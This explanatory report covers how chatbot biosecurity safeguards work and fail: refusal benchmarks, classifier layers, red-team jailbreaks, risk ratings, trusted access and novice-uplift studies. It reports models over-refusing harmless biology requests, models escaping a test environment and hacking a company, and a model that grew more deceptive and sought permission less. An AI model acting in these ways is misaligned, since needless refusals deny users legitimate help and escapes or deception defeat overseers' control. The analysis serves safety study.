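Combining these numbers into one list, with Claude at the top and the open-weight models at the bottom, would be misleading because the same model can score differently in different tests. For example, gpt-oss-120b refused 47.1% of high-risk prompts in SecureBio's test and 61.3% in Reflection's, although both used the same prompts and, presumably, the same published weights. In NBC's tests, it and the smaller gpt-oss model refused less than 3% of the time.

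NBC's figure is so much lower mainly because its reporters used a jailbreak, whereas SecureBio and Reflection asked directly. The 14-point gap between SecureBio and Reflection is harder to explain, but small differences in method could account for some of it. Reflection tried each prompt three times and SecureBio ten. Reflection also counted a blank response from a successful call as a refusal, while SecureBio graded the model's reasoning if there was any.

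Results can vary even more with different prompts. RefusalBench, an online leaderboard, lists a strict refusal rate of 82% for Grok 4.20 on dual-use prompts, close to its score in SecureBio's May test. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate is 17%, far below both of its SecureBio scores. Gemini still ranks third overall because the leaderboard's main score measures how well a model separates dangerous prompts from safe ones, which it can do without refusing most dual-use questions.

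How often a model refuses also depends on the task. GPT-5.5 answered about 98% or more of the harmless prompts in SecureBio's May test. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, by asking them to judge whether a piece of biology work should be accepted. One agent running GPT-5.5 refused 60% of the routine tasks. A filter outside the model caused two-thirds of those refusals before the model could respond.

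A model's refusal rate also doesn't measure how well it resists a determined attacker. In July 2026, the research non-profit FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. Weeks earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol had answered about a third of SecureBio's high-risk prompts.

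Both results can be right. SecureBio's score partly measures whether a company agrees with SecureBio's experts about which questions to refuse, and OpenAI may have chosen to allow some that they would refuse. FAR.AI measured how well a model's safeguards held when someone tried to break them. SecureBio's kind of test is closer to what the people in the Journal's article did, since as far as anyone has reported, they mostly asked their questions without trying to break the safeguards. The match is imperfect because SecureBio used specialists' questions, and most of the people in the article were asking about poisons.

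## How were ChatGPT's safeguards meant to work, and why not refuse every risky question?

OpenAI's first safeguard was training ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests. The *GPT-5 System Card*, the safety report OpenAI published with the model on 7 August 2025, describes a plan for classifiers, human reviewers and account bans to catch what the training missed.

The plan protected some parts of ChatGPT more than others. GPT-5 combined a fast model, which answered most questions, with a slower "thinking" model for harder ones, and software chose between them. OpenAI uses a published policy, the Preparedness Framework, to rate models' dangerous capabilities and decide what safeguards they need. It treated the thinking model as High capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological or chemical harm, so it put extra biological safeguards around that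 model and its smaller version. OpenAI did not say that these safeguards covered the fast model.

### One question's route through the safeguards

If someone asks the thinking model how to grow a dangerous virus, its training is the first safeguard that should limit the answer. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with turning biology into a weapon. It also trained the model never to give detailed, practical help with "high-risk dual-use" work, which includes designing, modifying or growing an agent that can copy itself. OpenAI did allow general scientific explanations.

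OpenAI had trained its earlier models to either answer or refuse a question, depending on whether it seemed acceptable. That works poorly in biology, where a general answer can be harmless and a detailed one dangerous. For GPT-5, the company used safe completion, which trains the model to give as much help as is safe. The person asking about the virus might learn how viruses multiply inside cells and why laboratories contain them, but should not get a working procedure.

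With safe completion, the model relies less on guessing who is asking, because its answer should be safe to give to either a student or an attacker. But it has to judge how much detail is safe. If it gives too much, the user gets part of a guide, whereas a refusal would have given them nothing.

Two classifiers check the conversation as it happens. The first is fast and checks only whether the conversation is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning classifier determines the response's risk category and whether the user may see the response. The checks cover the user's messages, the model's use of outside tools and the final answer, so they can block an answer the model has already written.

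OpenAI also scans conversations, partly with automated systems, for signs that a user may be trying to create a biological threat. Specialists in such threats review cases and can ban accounts. The company tries to stop banned users from returning under other accounts, and in extreme cases it may notify the police.

A ban can come after the user has read the answer, and OpenAI planned for that. If every earlier safeguard failed, it aimed to detect the misuse and respond before it caused severe harm. OpenAI expected an attacker to need weeks or months of persistent questioning, which would give reviewers time to notice. That assumption is reasonable for someone trying to make a virus, who would probably keep coming back with new problems, but much weaker for someone using a simple poison, who might need only one good answer.

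### What the test results measure

OpenAI tested the model's training without the classifiers, using two sets of difficult prompts. It counted a response as safe if the model refused or kept its answer too general to act on. Red-teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety had written one set while trying to get forbidden answers. The thinking model responded safely to 92.1% of those prompts, compared with 82.9% for o3, the model it replaced. The other set resembled the riskier requests of real users, and the thinking model responded safely to 95.7% of those, compared with 89.9% for o3.

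The model on its own therefore gave unsafe answers to about 8% of the red-teamers' prompts. OpenAI had chosen prompts that were likely to cause trouble, so this is not the error rate for ordinary use.

The topic classifier caught 96.0% of the relevant conversations (its recall), and 73.7% of its flags were correct (its precision). The reasoning classifier had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7% on a deliberately hard test set, which included dangerous exchanges that an earlier version had missed. OpenAI had accepted extra false alarms in order to miss less. It ran these tests for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, and did not repeat them for GPT-5.

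By a rough calculation, about 15 of every 1,000 prompts like the red-teamers' would produce an unsafe answer that reached the user. The model would answer about 79 unsafely, and the two classifiers would stop about 64 of those answers if they performed as they did in their own tests. The number reaching the user could be higher, because prompts that draw unsafe answers from the model may also be harder for the classifiers to catch, or lower, because the reasoning classifier's test was harder than most real conversations.

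OpenAI also hired 19 red-teamers with doctorates in biology to try to get past its safeguards. They spent about 380 hours on the thinking model and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that only three of the reports contained specific information practically useful for a biological weapon, and that its reasoning classifier would have blocked all three. The British government's AI Security Institute found one jailbreak that got past every layer, which OpenAI said it was fixing. According to OpenAI, anyone developing that jailbreak in practice would have set off many flags and eventually lost their account.

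In another comparison, red-teamers tried to get harmful biological answers from the thinking model and o3, and judged the thinking model safer only 60% of the time.

### Where the safeguards failed in the reported cases

Some users got detailed answers, so the training had failed and no classifier had stopped those answers in time. OpenAI later banned the accounts, so a person or an automated system did notice the conversations. When ChatGPT refused, the training or a classifier had worked as intended.

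It is harder to say why nothing blocked the bad answers, because the explanation depends heavily on which model gave them. The accounts of the Journal's article do not identify the model.

If it was the fast model, the biological classifiers may not have been running. That model was also somewhat easier to mislead in general. In OpenAI's jailbreak test on non-violent crime, it avoided unsafe answers 93.4% of the time, compared with 99.5% for the thinking model.

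If the classifiers were running, they may not have treated the question as dangerous. Most of the reported questions were about poisons, and OpenAI's published definition of high-risk dual-use biology covers only agents that copy themselves, which ricin does not. A request for ricin might still have counted as weaponisation, especially from a user who had spoken of killing someone, but the public summary of the categories is too short to be sure. A question about a purely chemical poison might not have counted as biology at all.

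Or the classifiers may have checked the right conversation for the right danger and made a mistake, as they sometimes did in testing.

OpenAI could extend the classifiers to more models, widen the list of dangers or train a more accurate classifier, but each of these would address only one of the problems.

How the failures were detected is almost as unclear. Automated scans, reviewers or both may have caught them. The Decoder reports that employees kept finding problematic responses after GPT-5's release, which suggests that staff found at least some of the failures by reviewing answers users had already received.

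According to Pearl, OpenAI told the Journal that it can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. The bans are consistent with that, since a banned user cannot ask a follow-up question from the same account. But even a company that reliably catches such users may have given some of them the information they wanted before banning them.

### What changed by GPT-5.6 and GPT-6

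OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in three versions, called Sol, Terra and Luna, eleven months after GPT-5 and about two weeks before the Journal's article. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several changes relevant to the reported failures.

Sol and Terra, the two more capable versions, have a new kind of classifier that monitors the model's internal activity while it writes. If that activity suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer and runs a separate check, then either blocks the rest or lets it continue. Unlike a later review, this can stop a harmful answer before the user has all of it.

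The two-stage check now covers all conversations with all three versions, so it no longer depends on whether a question reaches a thinking model. OpenAI also says it restricts some work with toxins for ordinary users. That would close the gap in the published GPT-5 categories, though the company does not link the change to the people who asked about poisons.

On a new set of difficult biology examples, the whole system had a recall of 94.8%. Its recall was 87.7% when judged on users' prompts and 89.7% when judged on the model's answers. The overall figure is presumably higher because the system can catch a bad exchange at either point. It isn't directly comparable with the 83.8% for GPT-5's reasoning classifier, because the two tests used different examples and the newer figure covers the whole system. OpenAI found the new reasoning classifier only comparable to the one it had used with GPT-5.5.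 It published no precision figure with the new recall figures, so outsiders cannot tell how many false alarms the system raised.

OpenAI also added options between doing nothing and banning a user. It can watch an account more closely, block more of its requests, cut off its access to advanced biology or invite the user to apply for trusted access. Other automated systems look for worrying patterns across several conversations.

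The company still assumes that an attacker would need repeated help and would keep running into refusals or bans, so it is less concerned about a single response getting past one layer of safeguards. The objection about simple poisons therefore still applies.

OpenAI kept the same safeguards for the models in its August 2026 update. In September it released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Detecting a warning sign in one conversation can therefore help prevent misuse by making ChatGPT more careful in the next.

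Astra also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in tests where only the conversation as a whole revealed a violent intention. That skill would matter with someone like the user who asked about ricin and spoke of killing their parents. But the tests covered self-harm and violence in general, so they do not show how Astra would handle a question about poison.

Less is public about GPT-6.2, the newest model. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists recent safety documents for GPT-6.1 Terra and several other products but none for GPT-6.2, so it is unclear whether or how its biological safeguards have changed since Astra.

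### Why not refuse every risky question?

OpenAI could have avoided most of the dangerous answers by making ChatGPT refuse every borderline request. But dangerous requests are rare and similar harmless ones are common, so most of those refusals would have blocked harmless requests.

Suppose 1,000 out of a million conversations about biology are dangerous. A filter that catches 84% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would stop 840 dangerous conversations and 9,990 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten blocked conversations would be harmless. These numbers are invented, but the same problem affects any filter that looks for something rare. A stricter filter would catch more of the remaining 160 dangerous conversations, but it would also block more students, doctors and researchers.

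According to The Decoder, OpenAI executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't say "no" too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. That is a serious reason, but OpenAI also has a commercial interest in a chatbot that rarely refuses, since annoyed customers can go elsewhere. Critics have repeatedly accused the company of putting such interests ahead of safety. The instruction is known only second-hand, without a date or the exact words. It may have been a warning against foolish refusals or pressure to answer more dangerous questions.

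In August 2025, OpenAI said publicly that its biology policy erred on the conservative side and that the more likely mistake was refusing harmless questions. Executives may have wanted ChatGPT to refuse fewer harmless questions.

OpenAI later tested successive models on severe, dual-use and harmless requests. The table shows how the balance moved, giving the share of each type that each model handled correctly without help from the classifiers. For harmless requests, handling them correctly means not refusing them.

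| Type of request | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 90.0% | 96.1% | 95.8% | 94.3% |
| Dual use | 92.1% | 95.5% | 92.6% | 91.1% |
| Harmless | 84.8% | 69.6% | 91.7% | 98.9% |

GPT-5.4 was the strictest of the four and refused about 30% of the harmless requests. GPT-5.6 Sol refused about 1% of them but was slightly less safe than GPT-5.4 on the other two kinds of request. OpenAI acknowledged that safety had fallen slightly since GPT-5.5.

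Companies face a trade-off between blocking researchers and helping poisoners, but better training can reduce both kinds of mistake at once. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI removed most of the needless refusals while the score on severe requests barely changed. GPT-5.6 Sol did clearly better than GPT-5.2 on both severe and harmless requests, and OpenAI reports that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 in the same way. The trade-off may exist partly because models cannot yet tell researchers and poisoners apart.

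GPT-5.6 Sol's scores here look much better than its result in SecureBio's test, partly because OpenAI applies its own policy and accepts a general answer as safe.

### Did Claude block disease investigators during an outbreak?

Chatbots can refuse too much. The Next Web reported that restrictions on Anthropic's Claude blocked researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, who were working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. Hantaviruses usually spread to people from rodents and can cause severe illness.

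This was probably the outbreak aboard the cruise ship MV Hondius in May 2026. In *As hantavirus outbreak unfolds, the CDC is missing in action, experts say*, Stobbe (2026) described experts' complaints that the agency was doing too little. By 24 June the CDC (2026) was ending its response. If Claude did delay some CDC researchers, the agency was already under pressure to move faster at the time.

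The evidence for the episode is thin. The Next Web gives it one sentence, without naming a source, in an article that draws on the Journal's. That sentence leaves out how many researchers were affected, what they had asked and whether the block delayed anything important.

In May 2026, an ordinary user, pell, described a similar experience in *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, a post on a technology forum. Pell had asked Claude Opus 4.7 how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine. Instead of an answer, pell got a notice that the model's safety filters had flagged the chat. The notice also said that the filters occasionally pause "normal, safe chats", and it included an option to continue with an older model.

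One anonymous post cannot confirm what happened at the CDC, but it makes the report more believable, because a filter that blocked a general question about a vaccine could easily have blocked a specialist's more detailed one.

### Trusted access for vetted scientists

Without information about its users, a chatbot has to give a CDC virologist and an anonymous stranger much the same answer. Trusted access is meant to let a company withhold dangerous detail from the public while still providing it to people who need it.

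OpenAI was already planning such a programme when it released GPT-5. By July 2026 it was running Trusted Access for Biology Research, which lets vetted organisations get more detailed answers from its main models. It also offers GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for biology and drug discovery introduced in April 2026.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), from June, says that only approved organisations can use that version, so a scientist cannot sign up alone. Each organisation must show that it does legitimate research with a public benefit, has proper safety oversight and can keep the model secure. *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists the kinds of institution OpenAI has in mind for defensive work, including public health agencies, national laboratories, universities, companies and non-profits. The CDC would appear to fit.

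OpenAI reviews each applicant's mission, intended use of the model and ability to control access to it. It also verifies that non-government applicants are genuine businesses or institutions and screens them for compliance problems. Government bodies go through a separate process. Approved customers must limit the model to staff who need it, guard against misuse by insiders and remove people who no longer need access. OpenAI monitors how customers use the model and can narrow or withdraw their access.

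In return they get a model that does not refuse sophisticated biology questions. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is also somewhat better at the work, scoring 63.2% on OpenAI's test of practical laboratory problems, compared with 55.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5.

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's biodefence plan also rules out using its models for dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful or more contagious. OpenAI still monitors organisations that use the main models through Trusted Access for Biology Research, and it blocks the most dangerous kinds of help.

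OpenAI does not use automated classifiers to block GPT-Rosalind-5.5's answers in real time. If the model's training fails, an approved user could receive a dangerous answer before anyone notices, as the banned ChatGPT users did. Unlike in those cases, OpenAI would know which organisation the user belonged to, and that organisation would have agreed to control its staff. OpenAI has since published a document on a successor, GPT-Rosalind-6, so these terms may have changed.

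The safety policy Anthropic had in 2025 similarly allowed it to give trusted users a model with reduced safeguards, as long as vetting, monitoring and other controls offered equivalent protection. The policy committed the company to setting criteria for choosing those users but did not specify them. If Claude did block the CDC's researchers, they presumably had no such arrangement, or it did not cover their work.

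Vetting can also fail. According to Tom's Guide, the researchers whom Anthropic cut off in 2026 had got around its geographic restrictions and taken steps to hide the purpose of their work. People willing to do that might lie on an application. Vetting could also exclude honest scientists, since a small laboratory may do valuable work without the security staff or formal oversight that OpenAI asks for.

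Trusted access would not have changed what happened to the people in the Journal's article, who as far as anyone knows were using ordinary accounts. It could help in cases like theirs only indirectly, by giving researchers another way to get detailed answers so that a company has less reason to give those answers to the public. OpenAI has not clearly made its public models stricter as a result, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 on the dangerous requests in OpenAI's own tests.

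## Did OpenAI lower GPT-5's risk rating?

OpenAI's public documents don't show that it lowered GPT-5's risk rating. According to The Decoder, the Journal reported that OpenAI flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 and downgraded the rating that autumn. But OpenAI kept describing GPT-5's thinking model and its successors as High capability in biology and chemistry through that autumn and into 2026. OpenAI may have made an internal change that it didn't publish.

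### What a High rating means

The policy in force at the time was OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company had updated that April. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model counts as High in biology and chemistry if, compared with the tools of 2021, it gives novices meaningful extra help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. "Novice" here means anyone with a basic relevant technical background.

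OpenAI may not release a model rated High until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. The next level, Critical, applies to a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could make a biological threat without human help if someone connected it to laboratory equipment. OpenAI must stop developing a Critical model until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels in the April update to its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). A downgrade would therefore have put GPT-5 below High, where the framework no longer requires special biological safeguards, though OpenAI could still have kept them.

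The rating measures what a model can do, and OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, so training GPT-5 to refuse more often would not be a reason to lower its rating. The release of equally capable chatbots by other companies would not be a reason either, because the rating compares GPT-5 with the tools of 2021. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards, but it must say so publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. The obvious good reason to lower GPT-5's rating would have been evidence that the model was less useful to novices than OpenAI had feared.

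The rating is also a poor guide to many of the conversations in the Journal's article. Most were about poisons, and a poisoning that killed one family would fall far short of severe harm as OpenAI defines it. OpenAI relies mainly on biological tests to rate both biological and chemical risk, since biological threats could be worse. A model rated below High could still give someone a usable answer about a poison.

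Staff run the tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group weighs all the available evidence before recommending what to do, so the rating does not depend on a test score alone. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

### From the June 2025 warning to GPT-5

OpenAI had said for weeks that a High rating was coming. On 18 June 2025, its executives said they expected forthcoming models to reach that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk* (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, expected "some of the successors of our o3 reasoning model" to reach it.

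The first product to get the rating was ChatGPT agent, released in July, which can carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* describes mixed test results. The agent answered four out of ten questions correctly on one difficult biology test, compared with 1.5 for o3, but did about as well as o3 on some other tests. Experts thought it could significantly help users, particularly those who already had laboratory experience.

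OpenAI gave GPT-5's thinking model the same rating on 7 August. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it was taking a precautionary approach because it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but considered it "on the cusp" of that ability. The rating was mainly meant to prepare the company for later updates, which might be more capable. The Decoder wrote more firmly that OpenAI flagged GPT-5 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards.

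The test results were also ambiguous. SecureBio tested a version of the thinking model without its usual refusals and found it broadly similar to o3, which OpenAI had not treated as High. The thinking model scored below the median expert at correcting mistakes in published laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by one percentage point at finding mistakes in unpublished protocols. It did better than the median expert on questions about practical virology problems, but so did the other models in that comparison.

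OpenAI could therefore have defended a rating below High from the start. If it lowered the rating a few months later, it might have dropped a precaution without learning anything new about the model.

### What OpenAI published that autumn

On 15 September, OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) put it in the High category "like GPT-5" and stated that the same biological safeguards applied.

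GPT-5.1 followed on 12 November. In the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it was "continuing to treat GPT-5.1 as High risk", as it had done for GPT-5 "at launch". OpenAI would hardly have written "continuing" if it had recently decided that this family of models no longer belonged in the High category, although "at launch", read very literally, leaves room for a change to GPT-5's own rating after August.

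OpenAI was clearer in its December document for GPT-5.2, where it wrote that it was continuing to treat the new thinking model as High, as it had the thinking versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5. It repeated that it had no definitive evidence and that the models were still on the cusp.

The GPT-5 system card also still gives the High rating. The current version cites research from 2026, so OpenAI has edited the card since launch without changing the rating. This is weaker evidence, because a system card mainly records what a company decided at launch.

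Later ratings also suggest that OpenAI made no lasting downgrade. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology "like other recent models". In May, it gave that rating to a fast model for the first time, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the first model rated Critical, but that rating was for cybersecurity (OpenAI, 2026). Astra had the kind of biological safeguards that a High rating requires, so OpenAI presumably still rated it at least High in biology. GPT-6.2's biology rating is unclear because the model has no listed safety document.

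### What might have changed instead

A formal downgrade of the thinking model's risk rating is the explanation that fits these documents least well. OpenAI would have had to lower the rating in the autumn and then, by December, either restore it or mislead the public about it.

The Journal's sources may have meant only GPT-5's fast model. OpenAI's public wording about that model was inconsistent. In August 2025 it applied the High rating to the thinking model in one passage and to "this launch" in another. In November it rated "GPT-5.1" as High without distinguishing the fast version from the thinking one. But in May 2026 it said that GPT-5.5 Instant was the first fast model rated High, which implies that the fast version of GPT-5.1 never was. If someone at OpenAI had assumed that the rating covered all of GPT-5, a decision to limit it to the thinking model would have looked like a downgrade.

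Another possibility is that OpenAI lowered its internal assessment but kept the public rating as a precaution. Employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, so they could have known about a change that outsiders never saw. None of these documents confirms this explanation, but it seems the most likely one because it fits both the Journal's claim and the public record, and because the evidence for the rating was limited from the start.

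OpenAI may instead have loosened the safeguards without changing the rating. That would fit the executives' reported wish for fewer refusals. In November, OpenAI described GPT-5.1's safeguards as "largely the same" as GPT-5's, which rules out removing them entirely but not smaller changes. The Decoder gives the downgrade only one sentence, and in a summary that short, a change in refusals could be mistaken for a change in the rating. The Journal's own wording may have been more specific.

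The problematic answers that employees kept finding were evidence that the safeguards were failing. The rating depends on how much the model could help a novice, so those answers do not show which explanation is right. Under the framework, OpenAI should review its safeguards when it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. That commitment applied whether or not anyone had changed the rating.

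### Why critics object to self-rating

The dispute is hard to settle partly because OpenAI wrote the scale, runs most of the tests and decides the rating. A High rating can delay a release and require the company to add safeguards, so OpenAI has a financial reason to prefer a lower one. Outsiders usually learn about a rating when OpenAI publishes it.

The threshold also leaves a lot to judgement. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that it is unclear whether a High model must enable 0.01% of novices to create a threat or all of them. A company using the first figure would rate far more models as High than one using the second. The critique also finds it very unclear how much assurance from the safeguards would be enough.

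When OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent as High, Transformer praised the precautions but objected that the public was relying on "the good graces of AI companies". A week earlier, xAI had released Grok 4 without any safety information. The Michael Dukakis Institute raised a similar concern about Astra's Critical rating in 2026. It acknowledged that OpenAI had disclosed an unusual amount, including facts against its own interest, but said nobody outside the company could tell whether "Critical" matched any other developer's rating.

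Experts have also questioned whether OpenAI follows its own rules. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that some experts thought the models might have reached a category that required OpenAI to pause their development. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity, one level below Critical. The case did not involve biology, but it raised the same problem of a company judging whether its own model was risky enough to require slowing its work.

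OpenAI defends itself mainly by pointing to its disclosure and caution. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its next model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It said it disclosed this because transparency with the public and safety researchers was important. It had created the framework in 2023, well before its models approached such abilities, to help it recognise and plan for progress. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI also described how it had assessed the model and promised to be open about the remaining risks.

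OpenAI can also cite decisions that put it at a disadvantage. It rated GPT-5 as High without definitive evidence. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had become more deceptive and less likely to ask for permission, according to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026). OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

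Outsiders also do some of the testing. SecureBio tested GPT-5, and the British government's AI Security Institute found seven attacks that worked broadly against ChatGPT agent's safeguards, all of which OpenAI fixed before release. These checks make it harder for OpenAI to understate a model's abilities at launch. They are less useful against a change made quietly months later, which is what the Journal reportedly described. The framework allows the Safety Advisory Group to seek independent opinions but does not require it to.

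### Who is responsible for biological risk now?

When OpenAI introduced the framework, it gave the technical work to a Preparedness team, which was to evaluate models, forecast risks and report regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. At the end of July 2026, days after the Journal's article, OpenAI disbanded the team, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Senior staff in existing teams took over its work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risk.

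OpenAI disputes that its Preparedness team was disbanded. On 18 August a spokesperson told The Next Web that the team still existed, and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. In both accounts, different people are responsible for different dangers, so the disagreement is mostly about whether those people still form a team.

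The Next Web argues that the new arrangement could work better if it puts the people assessing biological risk closer to the people building the models. It also argues that the change could leave nobody with a view of all the risks, and make it harder for assessors to object when their own team wants to release something. The reorganisation came far too late to explain a downgrade in autumn 2025, and no public evidence connects it to the Journal's article.

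A research leader under Jain is now responsible for biological risk. OpenAI did not name the leader in its reply. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February 2026, moved to studying AI that improves itself. Heidecke, who led safety systems when OpenAI rated GPT-5, left the company in July.

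## How much could such answers help someone cause harm?

OpenAI's High rating depends on how much a model could help a novice, and researchers' results vary widely with the task they give novices. On written biology questions, novices with chatbots do far better than novices with only the internet. In the largest public laboratory trial, chatbots made no significant difference to whether novices finished the work. But that trial used models from mid-2025 and tested skills for making a virus, whereas most of the questions in the Journal's article were reportedly about poisons.

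### Is a chatbot more dangerous than a book?

Pearl thought that, for now, reliable books were probably more dangerous than AI models. A good argument for this is that detailed books and scientific papers have been available for decades, yet biological attacks are rare and most known plots have failed. If attackers had lacked only information, more of them should have succeeded by now.

On this view, what they lack is materials and skill, and experts whose comments Alexe summarises said that the work takes repeated hands-on practice. Some of that skill is physical, such as keeping samples free of contamination or seeing at a glance that cells are unhealthy. Palacios, the virologist, made a similar point when he told the Times that he doubted an amateur could assemble a virus. If he is right, a detailed answer from ChatGPT mostly reduces how much a would-be attacker has to read.

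Biosecurity researchers and Anthropic reply that a chatbot, unlike a book, can help a beginner choose between conflicting instructions and recover from a failed attempt.

Some of them also think that the skill barrier is lower than it sounds. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak object to treating all practical know-how as one obstacle. They write for a group of SecureBio scientists with about 60 years of laboratory experience between them. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to run a whole procedure in weeks or months, but that learning to diagnose failures nobody has documented takes years. They accept that this diagnostic skill is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to misuse does not require it.

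They argue that ordinary people can learn the basics, citing the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the thousands of students, some still at school, who enter an international bioengineering competition each year. This shows that the skills are common, but it is weaker evidence about what a lone attacker could do, because most of those students had teachers and a working laboratory.

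Both sides therefore accept that expert judgement takes years to acquire. They disagree about whether an attacker needs it and whether a chatbot could supply it.

### What written tests show

The best-known evidence that chatbots have expert knowledge comes from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do.

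The test is hard enough that experts averaged 22.2%. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look things up, but not ask a colleague or a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues write that each question comes with four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones. With five statements, a guesser would succeed about once in 32 tries.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* points out that the questions leave out explicitly hazardous material, so a high score shows relevant knowledge rather than an ability to make a weapon.

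In newer tests, models must use software tools to complete longer jobs. Leading models match or beat human experts at tasks that combine biology with programming, according to *ABC-Bench* (2026). In one demonstration, an OpenAI model from 2025 wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which successfully carried out a common procedure. A user with such a robot would need less manual skill, though few people have one. The scores exclude any task a model refused, so they measure what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get from them.

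Models do worse when they have to decide what a laboratory should do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 real decisions from drug-discovery and genomics laboratories, giving them the records available at the time but hiding what the scientists had chosen. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents usually understood the earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints helped, which suggests that the models often had the necessary knowledge but failed to apply it, though a beginner would not know which hint to give.

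These were research decisions, which may be harder than following an established procedure. But OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, notes that scientists also deal with failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations in routine work. Tests built from the clean charts in published papers may miss these difficulties.

### Do beginners do better with a chatbot?

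A beginner may fail to get a correct answer from a model that can give one. To measure what people gain from chatbots, Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices questions from eight sets of biology tasks. Some participants could use several leading chatbots from 2025, while others had only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

On the virology test, novices with chatbots scored 27.7% and those without scored 5.1%. On a similar test about dangerous human pathogens, the scores were 41.3% and 10.4%. The novices with chatbots also beat the experts, who had worked without chatbots, on three of the four tests that had an expert score, including these two.

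Chatbots raised novices' overall accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about 3.4 times as high. The headline result, which Chan and colleagues repeat in their review, was that chatbots made novices 4.16 times more accurate. That figure is easy to misread because it compares odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, objects that a large multiple can hide how little the participants knew, and is right that people who get five questions in six wrong are not competent. However, experts mostly got these questions wrong too.

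Novices using chatbots often did worse than the chatbots alone. The novices seem to have overruled good answers or failed to ask for them, so practice might increase the benefit even if the models don't improve.

One of the eight task sets bears directly on the argument about books. The researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper for a long virology problem, and the advantage of having a chatbot disappeared. Novices with only the internet scored 58.2% and those with chatbots scored 53.4%, a difference too small to matter. Perhaps the chatbots had been helping mainly by finding and selecting the right information, which the paper now gave to everyone. The result is shaky because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. If the result holds up, the information was already public, as the sceptics say, but finding it is a large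 part of the work, as their opponents say.

The study has other weaknesses. Only ten people answered most of the written questions, and everyone knew whether they had a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the assisted participants gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. That is worrying, but the figure includes anyone who did not mention a problem, and some of them may never have asked anything a chatbot would refuse.

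### Studies of written attack plans

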